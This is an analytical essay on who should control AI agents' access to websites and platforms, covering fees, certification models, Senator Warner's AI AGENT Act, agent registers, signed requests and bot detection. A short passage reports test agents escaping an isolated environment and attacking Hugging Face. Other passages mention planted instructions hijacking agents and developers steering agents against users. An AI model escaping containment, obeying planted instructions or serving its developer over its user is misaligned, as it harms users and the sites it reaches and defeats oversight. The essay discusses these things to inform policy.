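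These replies answer Amazon's objections better than a newspaper's, because a newspaper cannot pay its reporters with revenue from a payment system that is not yet widely used. Pattison and colleagues allow for this by permitting restrictions based on cost.

Charging agents a fee may be the fairest such restriction. If a human visit earns a site three cents in advertising and an agent's visit earns nothing, a three-cent fee replaces the lost revenue and restricts users less than a ban would. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has let publishers charge AI crawlers in a similar way since July 2025. Charging a paying subscriber's agent would be harder to defend, although many publishers also show adverts to subscribers.

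Server load raises a similar cost issue. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may produce 20 times as much traffic as a human. At that rate, if 5% of a site's visitors switched to agents, its traffic would almost double (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95). Pattison and colleagues reply that most of the load from AI bots still comes from training crawlers, which their principles do not protect. That reply will get weaker as more people use agents. A rate limit or a fee would be a more lasting solution, and neither requires the owner to exclude agents altogether.

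Some venues exist so that people can talk to other people. Pattison and colleagues accept that such venues, support groups for example, may keep agents out. They also accept Wikipedia's ban on an agent that had been editing its pages. But they want owners to treat such exclusions as exceptional and to justify each one concretely. That seems too demanding for a small bereavement forum, because its members have an obvious reason to want human company and a user loses very little if the forum refuses their agent.

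### Agents that serve their developers

The delegation argument depends on the agent working for its user. Kapoor and colleagues admit that ensuring this is "far from solved", and that a company that starts out building loyal agents may later put its own interests first. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers may steer agents towards their own interests, and that no rule requires them to disclose the conflict. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts a human agent, who owes undivided loyalty to one principal, with an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on its trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers as well as its user.

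An agent that picks a worse water filter because the seller paid its developer is not serving its user faithfully. Kapoor and colleagues propose several safeguards. Users could run agents on their own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, developers could build on AI models that no platform can withdraw, and credentials could certify that an agent has a duty to put its user first. They expect local hardware to be too weak for some time, so many users would still have to trust a company.

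An agent's disloyalty to its user doesn't by itself entitle a marketplace owner to keep it out. The person wronged is the user, who might still prefer an imperfect agent to none. Amazon is also poorly placed to object on the user's behalf, because it earns money by influencing what shoppers see. If Amazon's own agent were the only one left, its customers would face a conflict of interest at least as serious. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* says policymakers must decide whether agents have to represent their users or may serve the companies that deploy them. A shopper can rarely tell from a finished purchase whose interests the agent served, and the shop can't easily tell either.

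## The case for access on conditions set by public law

An outside examiner with access to an agent's records may be able to tell whose interests the agent served, even when neither the shopper nor the shop can. This possibility supports a third view, certified access, under which neither the owner nor the user has sole control over whether an agent is admitted. Public law sets a standard for agents, and an owner must admit an agent that meets it but may refuse one that doesn't. An owner therefore cannot refuse an agent merely for being automated.

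Zhang and Xu have worked out the economics of this view, which they call certified delegation.

### An example with invented numbers

A developer is deciding whether to adapt its shopping agent to a marketplace. The work would cost 40 and create 100 in value, which the user, the developer and the marketplace's owner would divide. The developer has to spend the 40 before bargaining over its share.

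If the owner may refuse the agent, all three have to agree, and an equal split gives each of them about 33. The developer would lose 7, so it doesn't build.

If the owner may not refuse, the user and the developer need nobody else's consent and get 50 each. After the 40 cost of building, the developer now makes 10, so it builds the agent. But suppose the agent causes 70 worth of harm to other people, for example by exposing their data. The net value to society is then 100 − 40 − 70 = −10.

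Suppose the owner must admit the agent if it has a certificate, which costs the developer 5 and cuts the harm to 15. The developer still makes 5, so it builds the agent, and society gains 100 − 40 − 5 − 15 = 40.

| Rule | Developer's profit from building | Does it build? | Harm to others | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner may refuse any agent | −7 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Owner may refuse no agent | 10 | Yes | 70 | −10 |
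| Owner must admit certified agents | 5 | Yes | 15 | 40 |

If certification costs more than 10, the developer would give up, although society would still gain from the agent at any cost below 45. An expensive standard can therefore keep out agents that do more good than harm.

An owner could solve the developer's problem without any law by promising in advance to charge a fixed fee of 15, if the developer trusted the promise. The user and the developer would then split the remaining 85 equally, and the developer's 42.50 would cover its costs. But owners often keep the power to change their minds, as SAP does by reserving the right to end access to its APIs. A private deal would also do nothing about the harm to outsiders.

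### How the model works

In Zhang and Xu's model, each party chooses how much to invest. The model has four steps:

1. Lawmakers decide who controls whether an agent may operate a user's account.
2. The user, the developer and the owner each invest. The user sets up tasks and learns to supervise the agent, the developer adapts the agent to the site, and the owner improves log-in security and fraud prevention. None of them can recover the money.
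3. They bargain over the gain.
4. The agent goes to work, and each party receives its share.

If *u*, *d* and *o* are the investments of the user, developer and owner, the gain is

*V* = *B* × *u*^α × *d*^β × *o*^γ

Here *B* sets the scale, and α, β and γ measure how much each party's investment matters. Because the terms multiply, each investment is worth more when the other parties invest too. The harm to the owner and to outsiders is

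*K* = *r* / (1 + *s* × *d*)

where *r* is the harm from an agent whose developer has invested nothing, and *s* measures how well the developer's investment reduces it.

The parties divide the gain by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution across every possible order of joining the deal. Three parties can join in six orders. In the example above, when the owner may refuse, there is no gain until all three have joined, so the last to join contributes the whole 100. Each party is last in two of the six orders and gets a third. When the owner may not refuse, its joining adds nothing, and the user and the developer get half each.

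In the full model, pairs can also produce something. A user and an owner can manage without the agent, since the user can shop by hand. A developer and an owner can build an official integration. A user and a developer can run the agent without the owner's cooperation, but only if the law protects them. If UO, DO and UD stand for what each pair can produce, the developer's share is

[2(*V* − *K*) + UD + DO − 2UO] / 6

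UD is zero under platform control and positive under user control. User control therefore gives the user and the developer an extra sixth of UD each, which comes out of the owner's share. Because UD grows with what they invest, they invest more. The owner in this model never shuts the agent out, since the threat alone causes hold-up.

The formula also shows why user control is weak. The developer pays the whole cost of making its agent safer but receives only a third of the benefit, because *K* counts for two-sixths in its share. It therefore spends too little on safety.

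Certified delegation puts a ceiling on *K*. An agent that stays under the ceiling gets the protection of user control, and the owner may refuse any agent that doesn't. To meet a ceiling *k*, the developer has to invest at least (*r*/*k* − 1) / *s*. In the main simulation, *r* is 0.15, *s* is 2 and the best ceiling is 0.0305, so the developer has to invest about 1.96.

### The simulations

Zhang and Xu's main simulation, which is illustrative like the others, gives these results in arbitrary units:

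| Regime | Developer's investment | Welfare | Shortfall from the ideal of 10.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | 1.01 | 8.78 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 8.99 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.86 | 9.5% |

Taking away the owner's veto barely changes the developer's investment. About four-fifths of the improvement from replacing platform control with certified delegation comes from the standard, which makes the developer invest almost twice as much. But the model treats the developer's investment as a single number, so money spent on audit logs also makes the agent better at shopping. Some real compliance spending doesn't improve the agent, so the simulation probably overstates the benefits of certification.

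A second simulation loosely resembles the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. There too, productive investment contributes far more to the notional gain from certification than lower harm does, at $3.73 billion a year compared with $0.05 billion.

The standard also has to be set within a narrow range. Certified delegation outperformed both other regimes only when the ceiling was between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range that Zhang and Xu tested. Even at the best ceiling, the developer might not choose to certify without a subsidy or lower access fees.

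Certified delegation did best in 13 of 14 variations on the model. But the paper still contains a reminder to match its list of variations to the simulation code before submission, and its output figures do not add up to its welfare figures. The model gives a clear reason why conditional access could do better than either extreme, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

Zhang and Xu would set a higher standard for an agent that operates someone's account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat than for one that compares prices, because the WeChat agent can read messages from people who never authorised it. They would also certify tasks separately, so permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them.

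### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a U.S. bill along these lines. He released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

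The June draft would apply to consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A campus or a local newspaper would keep full control of its venue. SAP apparently would too, because the draft covers only consumer-facing companies, but SAP's business customers find it especially hard to leave.

Users of a covered platform could appoint an agent to shop, post and change account settings for them "on the same terms as a user". The agent would get no more access than its user has. The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, so it could not keep a flat ban like eBay's. If the platform connected its own agent to its services, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection.

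The platform could limit heavy use or charge for it, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. Server load would justify such terms, but lost advertising revenue probably would not, because it is not a cost of running the interface.

Agents would have duties to their users, which no contract could waive. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data and use it only for the services the user has delegated;
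- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records that the user can ask to see;
- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent.

An agent that chose a worse water filter because the seller had paid its developer would breach these duties.

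Developers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC could let them register simply by declaring that they comply. The FTC or an outside certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an agent might operate for months before anyone examined it. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless evidence showed otherwise. The registration requirement would also cover hobbyists, because the draft treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers.

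Platforms would set their own privacy and security standards, within limits, and file them with the FTC for publication. If a platform refused an agent under those standards, the draft lays down a procedure:

1. The platform reports the basis for the refusal to the FTC and gives the agent's provider its reasons.
2. The provider has 14 days to meet the standards, a period that the draft marks as provisional. The platform may keep the agent out in the meantime.
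3. The provider may appeal to the FTC, which can grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information that the platform submitted.
4. The report becomes public, without personal or commercially sensitive details.

The draft would leave owners with more power than Zhang and Xu's model does, because the platform would still write the security rules and make the first decision. American courts use much the same "arbitrary or capricious" test to review federal agencies, so the draft would in effect treat a large platform as a regulator and give it some of a regulator's obligations. But it sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal, and a small developer may not survive a long wait.

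### Lessons from the telephone network

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) traces the bill to rules that opened up the telephone network. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach other companies' devices. The monopolies had warned that outside equipment could damage the network. In the 1970s the FCC addressed that concern with a registration scheme that amounted to certified access, since customers could plug in any device that met published technical standards.

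Goodman's other precedent is number portability. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required landline companies to let customers take their numbers to a competitor, and the FCC later extended the rule to mobile companies. Goodman credits such rules with increasing competition and eventually helping to make the internet possible.

The precedents are good evidence that lawmakers can open a private network without ruining it. But the telephone companies were monopolies that regulators already supervised closely, while a platform can have 50 million customers and still face strong competition. Agents are also harder to test than telephones because their behavior may change when a developer updates the model or a web page contains hidden instructions, so a certifier would have to keep checking them.

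More recent attempts have gone less well. In 2019 Warner introduced the ACCESS Act, which would have required large social networks to work with competing services, but Congress never passed it. Goodman adds that the European Union has found similar provisions in its Digital Markets Act difficult to enforce.

### Whether anyone can certify an agent

Goodman doubts that anyone can yet do the auditing the bill requires. A log can show that an agent bought a particular water filter, but it cannot reliably show why. The agent also has to guess what its user wants, because people rarely spell out how they weigh price, quality, status and ethics. An examiner may therefore struggle to tell an honest wrong guess from a choice that served the developer.

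This is a serious problem for the duty of loyalty, but less so for the conditions that protect owners and outsiders. An examiner can test fairly directly whether an agent identifies itself, keeps to a rate limit and stops when its user withdraws permission. Lawmakers could make access depend on those conditions first and punish disloyalty when there is evidence of it. Goodman also thinks a law can be ahead of the technology if public institutions are strong enough to advance auditing methods.

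Goodman warns that parts of the bill, especially registration, may assume more independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. An administration could, for instance, press the FTC to remove a developer it disliked from the register or to treat a friendly platform leniently.

Outside certifiers would reduce the FTC's daily role. Zhang and Xu point out that a platform knows its own systems best but may use safety rules to exclude rivals, while a government agency has fewer conflicts of interest but is slower. They favour independent auditors under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it admits.

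Independence is difficult to secure, though. The draft would disqualify a certifier if a single platform or agent provider owned it, controlled it or supplied most of its revenue, but three platforms could still supply a third each. A certifier that depends on developers' fees would instead have an incentive to be lenient, because strict examinations might send its customers elsewhere. Large developers might welcome a standard too costly for newcomers. Zhang and Xu's safeguards include published standards, a right of appeal and liability for certifiers whose reviews are corrupt or grossly negligent.

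The bill also leaves a gap for the most disputed kind of agent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not address an agent that controls its user's browser and deals with the platform as the user. The bill is written for agents that come in through a separate "door". Perplexity's Comet works through the browser, and so do the agents that Imas and Fradkin's narrower right would protect. A platform could argue that once it has built the door, it may block all browser agents. A developer might also see no reason to register while its agent can still work through the browser.

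The bill also doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Zhang and Xu would hold the developer responsible when an agent exceeds its authority and the user responsible for fraudulent instructions. The June draft only requires the FTC to set up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes.

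Compulsory interfaces could create security risks by giving attackers another way in. On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Around 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR that Davis Wright Tremaine cites. Warner mentioned the incident when presenting the bill, and the incident supports strict security conditions for agents that request access. But a register of shopping agents would not have stopped this attack, because the agents were still in testing and had no user's permission to be there.

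## The case for rules that follow the agent

Owner control, users' rights and certified access are competing views on who should decide whether an agent may enter a venue. Supporters of a fourth view would start with the agent instead of the venue. They want rules that apply to the agent, and to the people and companies behind it, wherever it goes. An agent may visit dozens of sites on one errand, and each owner sees only what happens on its own site.

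Advocates of rules that follow the agent object partly to the differences between venues' rules. An agent that places orders by itself breaks eBay's rules, needs a human review step in Shopify shops and has to identify itself on Amazon. A developer can cope with that by following the strictest rule or programming the agent differently for each site. Harm that no single venue owner can see is a more serious problem.

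### Forty pharmacies

Suppose a parent asks an agent to make sure the family doesn't run out of children's fever medicine this winter. The city has 40 pharmacies that sell online. Each has 50 packs and allows two per customer. The agent takes the instruction literally and orders two packs from every pharmacy, 80 in all. If 25 parents' agents do this, they buy all 2,000 packs in the city. The same stock would serve 1,000 families at two packs each.

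Each pharmacy saw only customers who kept to its limit. No agent broke a rule, and no parent meant any harm. A person could place 40 orders by hand, but few would bother. No pharmacy can solve the problem alone. Even if all of them cut their limits to one pack, 50 agents could still empty the city's pharmacies, and a family with two sick children would have to shop twice.

Harm can also spread across venues because many businesses use the same product. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, imagines several businesses that manage their stock with one company's agent. An attacker who plants malicious instructions on a supplier's website could sabotage or hijack the agent at all of them, while each business sees only its own malfunction. Chan suggests pooling anonymised records of agents' behaviour to find such failures early, much as the US Financial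 Stability Oversight Council looks for risks across the financial system. However, competitors may be reluctant to share their records, and the United States set up the council only after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Licence plates and registers

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes a basic obstacle to tracing harm: agents act for millions of people, but a website's server detects only the intermediary. Chan and colleagues would address this with "identity binding", which links the verified identity of a person or company to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed for a purpose such as legal action.

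An agent ID would contain that link and any certificates the agent has, such as one stating what data it collects. Chan and colleagues also propose systems for reporting incidents and for undoing an agent's actions. A venue owner would have to read the IDs, keep records, report incidents and sometimes reverse a transaction. Early adopters would gain little, because an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it.

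In the pharmacy example, IDs would help only if somebody added up the orders. Whoever did so might learn which families were buying medicine and where, and many customers would reasonably object. A system that gave pharmacies only a running total for each household would be less intrusive, but someone would have to build it and persuade all 40 pharmacies to use it.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes making the identification of agents a legal requirement. The proposal draws on how the law treats corporations, which are also artificial actors. Anyone with a claim against a company can look up where to send the legal papers without tracking down its shareholders. A public register of agents could similarly name a person or business that answers for each one. Private registers can manage relations among their own members, but Hadfield argues that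 they cannot manage relations with outsiders whom an agent affects.

Anyone dealing with an agent, including a venue owner, could be legally required to check its registration, just as employers must already check that a new employee may work in the country. If the authorities revoked an agent's registration, every law-abiding venue would have to turn it away, so the register would work as an "off-switch". Senator Warner's bill combines its register with a right of access to large platforms, but Hadfield's proposal is about accountability and would leave an owner free to refuse a registered agent for other reasons.

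Mistakes do more harm when an off-switch works everywhere. If one shop wrongly bans an agent, its user can try another shop, but an agent that wrongly loses its registration can't be used at any shop. Revoking a registration would therefore need better safeguards than a shop's ban, including a quick appeal.

Registration alone wouldn't prevent the medicine shortage either, because all 25 agents could be properly registered. Hadfield presents registers as a foundation on which lawmakers can build other rules. In this case they would need a rule that limits a household's total purchases across all sellers.

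### Who pays for the harm

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that any penalty has to fall on people or companies because agents don't by default value money, freedom or reputation. A fine, a prison sentence or neighbourhood gossip would therefore not deter them.

Kolt uses agency law as a guide but does not apply it directly to AI agents, because that could backfire. People who act through others are generally less liable when they have less control over them, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to put it right. Another useful rule, from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, is that a person can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent.

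By those standards the developer is more responsible for the medicine shortage than the parent, because it could have made the agent ask how many packs the family needed. The developer might reply that nobody could have foreseen the shortage, and agency law does limit liability to foreseeable harm. But Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

A more basic difficulty is that buying two packs from each of 40 shops is probably not a legal wrong. The families who found empty shelves had no contract with the developer, and each lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Liability works better for harms that the law already recognises, such as fraud or copyright infringement.

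Even then, it can be hard to find someone to sue. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a general, lawful instruction. The developer can say its product has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the software.

Mukherjee and Chang would have courts treat the system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. The goals it pursued would be evidence of their intent, its predictions of what they foresaw, and its safety design of the care they took. Courts would then use a map of causes to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. This seems workable if good records exist, but it would still require a long and expensive lawsuit.

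Liability would burden venue owners the least, since they would mainly have to keep logs and produce them when needed. Owners might also be more willing to admit agents, because they could recover their losses. But Kolt warns that if specialised agents had to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, well-funded developers might stop making them and leave the work to less careful companies.

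### Credentials that any venue can read

Chaffer puts more faith in open protocols, which are shared technical rules that no single platform controls. Under a "Know Your Agent" standard, modelled loosely on the checks that banks make on customers, every agent would have at least:

- a credential that distinguishes it from other agents;
- a link to the person or organisation that authorised it;
- a statement of what it may do and how the user can withdraw permission;
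- records that show whether it kept to its instructions.

Owners would have to accept credentials that others issue instead of requiring their own. A small developer could then use one set of credentials at every venue, and an agent's good record at one shop could count at the next.

Chaffer acknowledges that platforms would still control access even if agents had perfect credentials. Amazon could use a protocol to verify who sent an agent and still refuse to sell to that agent. Open protocols would therefore replace platform permission only if a law or strong commercial pressure made owners honour them.

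### Intermediaries that already write common rules

Some private companies already write rules that apply across many venues. Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt"* reports that one of them, Cloudflare, added identically worded default requests to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains, allowing search and refusing AI training.

Cloudflare's rules for agents changed quickly in 2026. On 1 July, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September new domains would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with adverts. They reasoned that an advert shows the owner meant the page for a person. Sites that blocked training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft.

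On 21 August, Lee, in *Say it once*, revised the plan. Crawlers with both purposes could keep their access to sites that disallowed training if they met four conditions, such as honouring a request not to train and showing owners which pages they had made available for training. New sites that didn't depend on adverts would start with no blocks at all. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) then presented the result on 15 September as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a guide for online shops, gives these starting settings:

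| Site | Search | Training | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, funded by adverts | Allow | Disallow | Block on pages with adverts |
| New, without adverts | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Existing, with the old "Block AI bots" setting on | Allow | Disallow | Block on pages with adverts |
| Existing, with that setting off | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Sites that had already chosen their own settings mostly kept them. Owners can change the defaults, and Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further controls over personal agents in November. But Cloudflare still decides what counts as an "agent" and which settings most new sites start with. It rewrote those rules within eleven weeks. The three companies in the shared model run the crawlers that the July plan would have blocked. It is unclear how much they influenced the change, but a small developer would probably have had less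 influence.

Cloudflare also has a private version of Hadfield's off-switch. A bot's operator can earn "Verified" status by representing itself honestly and not abusing its access. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". PPC Land reports that Cloudflare removed Perplexity's verified status in 2025 after documenting crawlers that Perplexity had not declared.

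Card networks could gain similar influence over purchases. Chaffer describes Mastercard's credentials for agents and a Visa protocol meant to be an industry-wide standard.

Intermediaries can see harm that owners miss. If pharmacies use Cloudflare about as often as other sites do, the company handles traffic for about eight of the 40 and could in principle notice 16 packs going to one household. If the parent used a single card, the card network would see all 40 payments, though usually not the items bought. But an intermediary's mistakes also spread further, since Cloudflare could shut a misjudged agent out of eight pharmacies instead of one.

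Chan warns that a company running this kind of infrastructure could favour some agents, for example by secretly exempting them from its defences against bots. The temptation is greater if the company also builds agents or earns money from their developers. Chan had seen no evidence of this and therefore recommends that governments monitor for it before doing more. Monitoring alone seems too cautious for a company with Cloudflare's reach. Having to publish its criteria and hear appeals would be a small burden compared with the harm a wrongful exclusion could do to a developer.

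A government agency that controlled the off-switch could face the same political pressure that Goodman fears at the FTC. But a public register would at least make it clearer who was responsible and which court could review the decision.

### A hospital, a forum and a shop

Venue owners can reply that no general rule suits every venue. A hospital that takes bookings from agents has to know which patient each one represents. A forum for people leaving violent partners should collect as little information about visitors as possible. A shop mainly needs to know that somebody will pay. A rule that every agent must name its user would suit the hospital but could endanger people on the forum.

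Cloudflare's experience partly supports the owners. Lee points out that a furniture shop may want AI companies to train on its pages so that chatbots recommend its sofas, while a publisher may want to appear in search but keep its articles out of training. Cloudflare ended up with different defaults for the two kinds of site.

However, this reply works better against uniform rules on admission than against uniform rules on responsibility. A car has the same licence plate on every road, but the speed limit depends on the road. Similarly, uniform rules could require every agent to be traceable to someone who answers for it, keep records and stop when its user withdraws permission. Each venue could still decide how fast agents may work, which tasks need a person's approval and whether to admit agents at all. Identity binding can work for the forum too, because it need not reveal the user's name.

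Venues would then enforce some duties set by public law. Credit cards already work this way. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, a customer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, and the card company has to investigate. *Consumer Agents* reports that card companies handled about 109 million such disputes in North America in 2024, more than all US federal and state courts handled combined. The average dispute was for less than $100, too little for most people to go to court over. The law applies in every shop that takes credit cards, but each shop can still set its own prices and returns policy.

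A combined system could solve the pharmacy problem. Suppose the law limited each household to six packs a month across all sellers, and pharmacies had to check the household's running total before selling to an agent. The 25 agents could then buy a total of at most 150 packs a month instead of 2,000. A pharmacy could still set a lower limit or insist on speaking to the parent.

*Consumer Agents* acknowledges that making businesses act as regulators extends the state's reach in "arguably unaccountable ways". A pharmacy that refuses an order could blame the law, while the authorities could say the pharmacy made the decision. A small pharmacy would also probably pay a company such as Cloudflare to do the checking, giving such intermediaries even more power. A free public service for checking registrations would reduce that dependence, but owners could use it only if they knew which customers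 were agents.

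## Whether owners can detect agents and make rules stick

The simplest way for an owner to detect agents is to check the names their software sends. A program that requests a web page normally identifies itself in a line of text called a User-Agent header. For example, the software that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users sends "ChatGPT-User", and the equivalent for Claude sends "Claude-User".

But software can send any name. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new way for websites to set terms for agents, points out that robots.txt cannot verify whether a visitor using the name GPTBot is really OpenAI's training crawler. A false name can get an unwelcome bot onto a site and get an honest developer blamed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) concluded that impostors could explain some of the rule-breaking that seemed to come from well-behaved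 bots.

An agent can also have an innocent reason for using a browser's name. If it works through Chromium, the open-source software underlying Google's Chrome, it may have to identify itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. Owners can check network addresses too, but a developer may rent those from a cloud company, and an address doesn't necessarily show who is renting it.

### Signed requests

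In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google propose a more reliable method that uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The developer keeps a private key for creating signatures and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check a signature but not create one.

For an agent that is shopping for a water filter, signing would work like this:

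1. The developer publishes its public key at a web address that it controls.
2. Before the agent asks a shop for a page, it uses the private key to sign a short text. The text includes the shop's domain name, the times between which the signature is valid, an identifier for the key and the address where the developer publishes it.
3. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the text or if the signature has expired.
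4. The shop decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down, charge it or turn it away.

A shop can leave the third step to a network company such as Cloudflare. The method works even if the shop and the developer have never dealt with each other, which helps small developers that could never negotiate with every website.

The draft recommends that a signature last no more than 24 hours. Until it expires, someone who copied a basic signature could reuse it at the same shop, even for a different page. Developers can reduce that risk by having the agent sign the page's address too. Protecting the contents of an order takes another step, which is optional in the draft, but shops that accept orders from agents should probably require it.

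In May 2025, Meunier (2025) told the web-protocol group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, about two early drafts. The IETF's working group on web bot authentication published its own first version on 1 September 2026, as a work in progress valid until 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaced it. Some developers were evidently signing requests already, because Meunier and Major mention existing deployments that still use an older format.

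### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the signer held a key published at the developer's address. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The shop would still not know whether a user had asked for a water filter or agreed to the price.

A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let developers publish a card stating an agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. A developer could still state ten requests a minute and send a thousand, but the shop could at least show which address had exceeded its stated rate, as long as the agent kept signing its requests.

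The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose would link an agent to a person or company. The IETF draft deliberately omits this link and doesn't cover delegation. Omitting the link keeps users' names out of the exchange, but a shop can then act only against the address, which punishes every user of that product.

A developer can abandon an address with a bad record and set up another. Meunier and Major say their method is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them from one visit to the next. Signing can help developers with good reputations, but those that expect to be blocked have a reason to avoid it, so owners will still have to look for unsigned agents among their human visitors.

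### A detector's mistakes

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready shops are for agents, cites research showing that websites can tell browsing agents from people by their behaviour. But when agents are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the visitors it flags as agents.

Suppose a hypothetical website gets 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them from agents, and its detector flags 90% of agent visits and 1% of human visits. The detector would correctly flag 18,000 of the 20,000 agent visits and wrongly flag 9,800 of the 980,000 human visits. About 35% of the 27,800 flagged visits would be human.

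In general, if *a* is the share of visits that agents make, *c* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of humans that it wrongly flags, the human share of flagged visits is

*f* × (1 − *a*) / [*f* × (1 − *a*) + *c* × *a*]

The table changes one number at a time:

| Case | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
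| Detector catches 99% of agents | 19,800 | 9,800 | 33% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of people | 18,000 | 980 | 5% |
| Agents make 20% of visits | 180,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| Half of the agents sign, and the owner runs the detector only on unsigned visits | 9,000 | 9,800 | 52% |

A flag becomes much more reliable when the detector wrongly flags fewer people, but only slightly more reliable when it catches more agents. As a side effect, signed requests make each flag weaker evidence that a visitor is an agent. They remove honest agents from the visits the detector has to judge, so agents make up a smaller share of those that remain. The detector flags as many people as before, but people now account for more than half of the flags.

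The harm to people who are wrongly flagged depends on what the site does to flagged visitors. If it delays them by one second, the 9,800 people lose less than three hours in total. If it blocks them, and 3% of those people would have bought something at a profit of $5, the site loses $1,470. Blocking 18,000 agents that each cost a cent in server load saves only $180, so the site would do better to let the agents in.

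Many sites compromise by giving suspicious visitors a puzzle to solve. But research cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* found that these puzzles don't reliably stop agents, and Kim and colleagues note that they make websites more annoying for people.

Owners whose visitors have accounts can gather evidence over many visits before closing one. Suppose someone who never uses an agent visits 100 times, and the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each visit. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance of ten or more is less than one in a million, while an agent that made all 100 visits would collect about 90 flags. Closing accounts after ten flags would therefore be much safer than after one.

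Real mistakes probably aren't independent, though. A person with an unusual browser or assistive device might look like an agent on every visit and quickly reach ten flags. An owner should let the account holder explain before closing the account, however many flags there are.

### Who reads and obeys robots.txt

An owner needs to detect fewer agents if most of them follow the rules voluntarily. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues tested whether bots do this on a busy website run by their university. They posted four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The baseline version had almost no restrictions. In the others, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, to use only one section of the site, or to keep out entirely. They exempted eight search-related bots from the two stricter rules.

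For the waiting rule, Kim and colleagues measured the share of gaps between visits that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other rules, they measured the share of requests that went to something the file allowed. These are the results for some of the main types:

| Type of visitor | Wait 30 seconds | Use one section only | Keep out entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
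| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| AI training-data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| Search-optimisation (SEO) crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Browsers run by software without a visible window | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average for all types | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

On average, bots obeyed less as the rules got stricter, probably because waiting half a minute only delays a bot briefly, while keeping out means giving up the whole visit. Some of the obedience was also accidental, since many bots were already slow enough under the baseline file, and a bot that came only once counted as having waited.

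The row for AI assistants is less informative than it looks because its figures are identical to those for a single bot, ChatGPT-User. Within the other types, bots varied widely. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot all scored 100% when robots.txt barred them. Applebot scored 4.3%, even though Apple promises that it will respect robots.txt, but impostors may have lowered its score.

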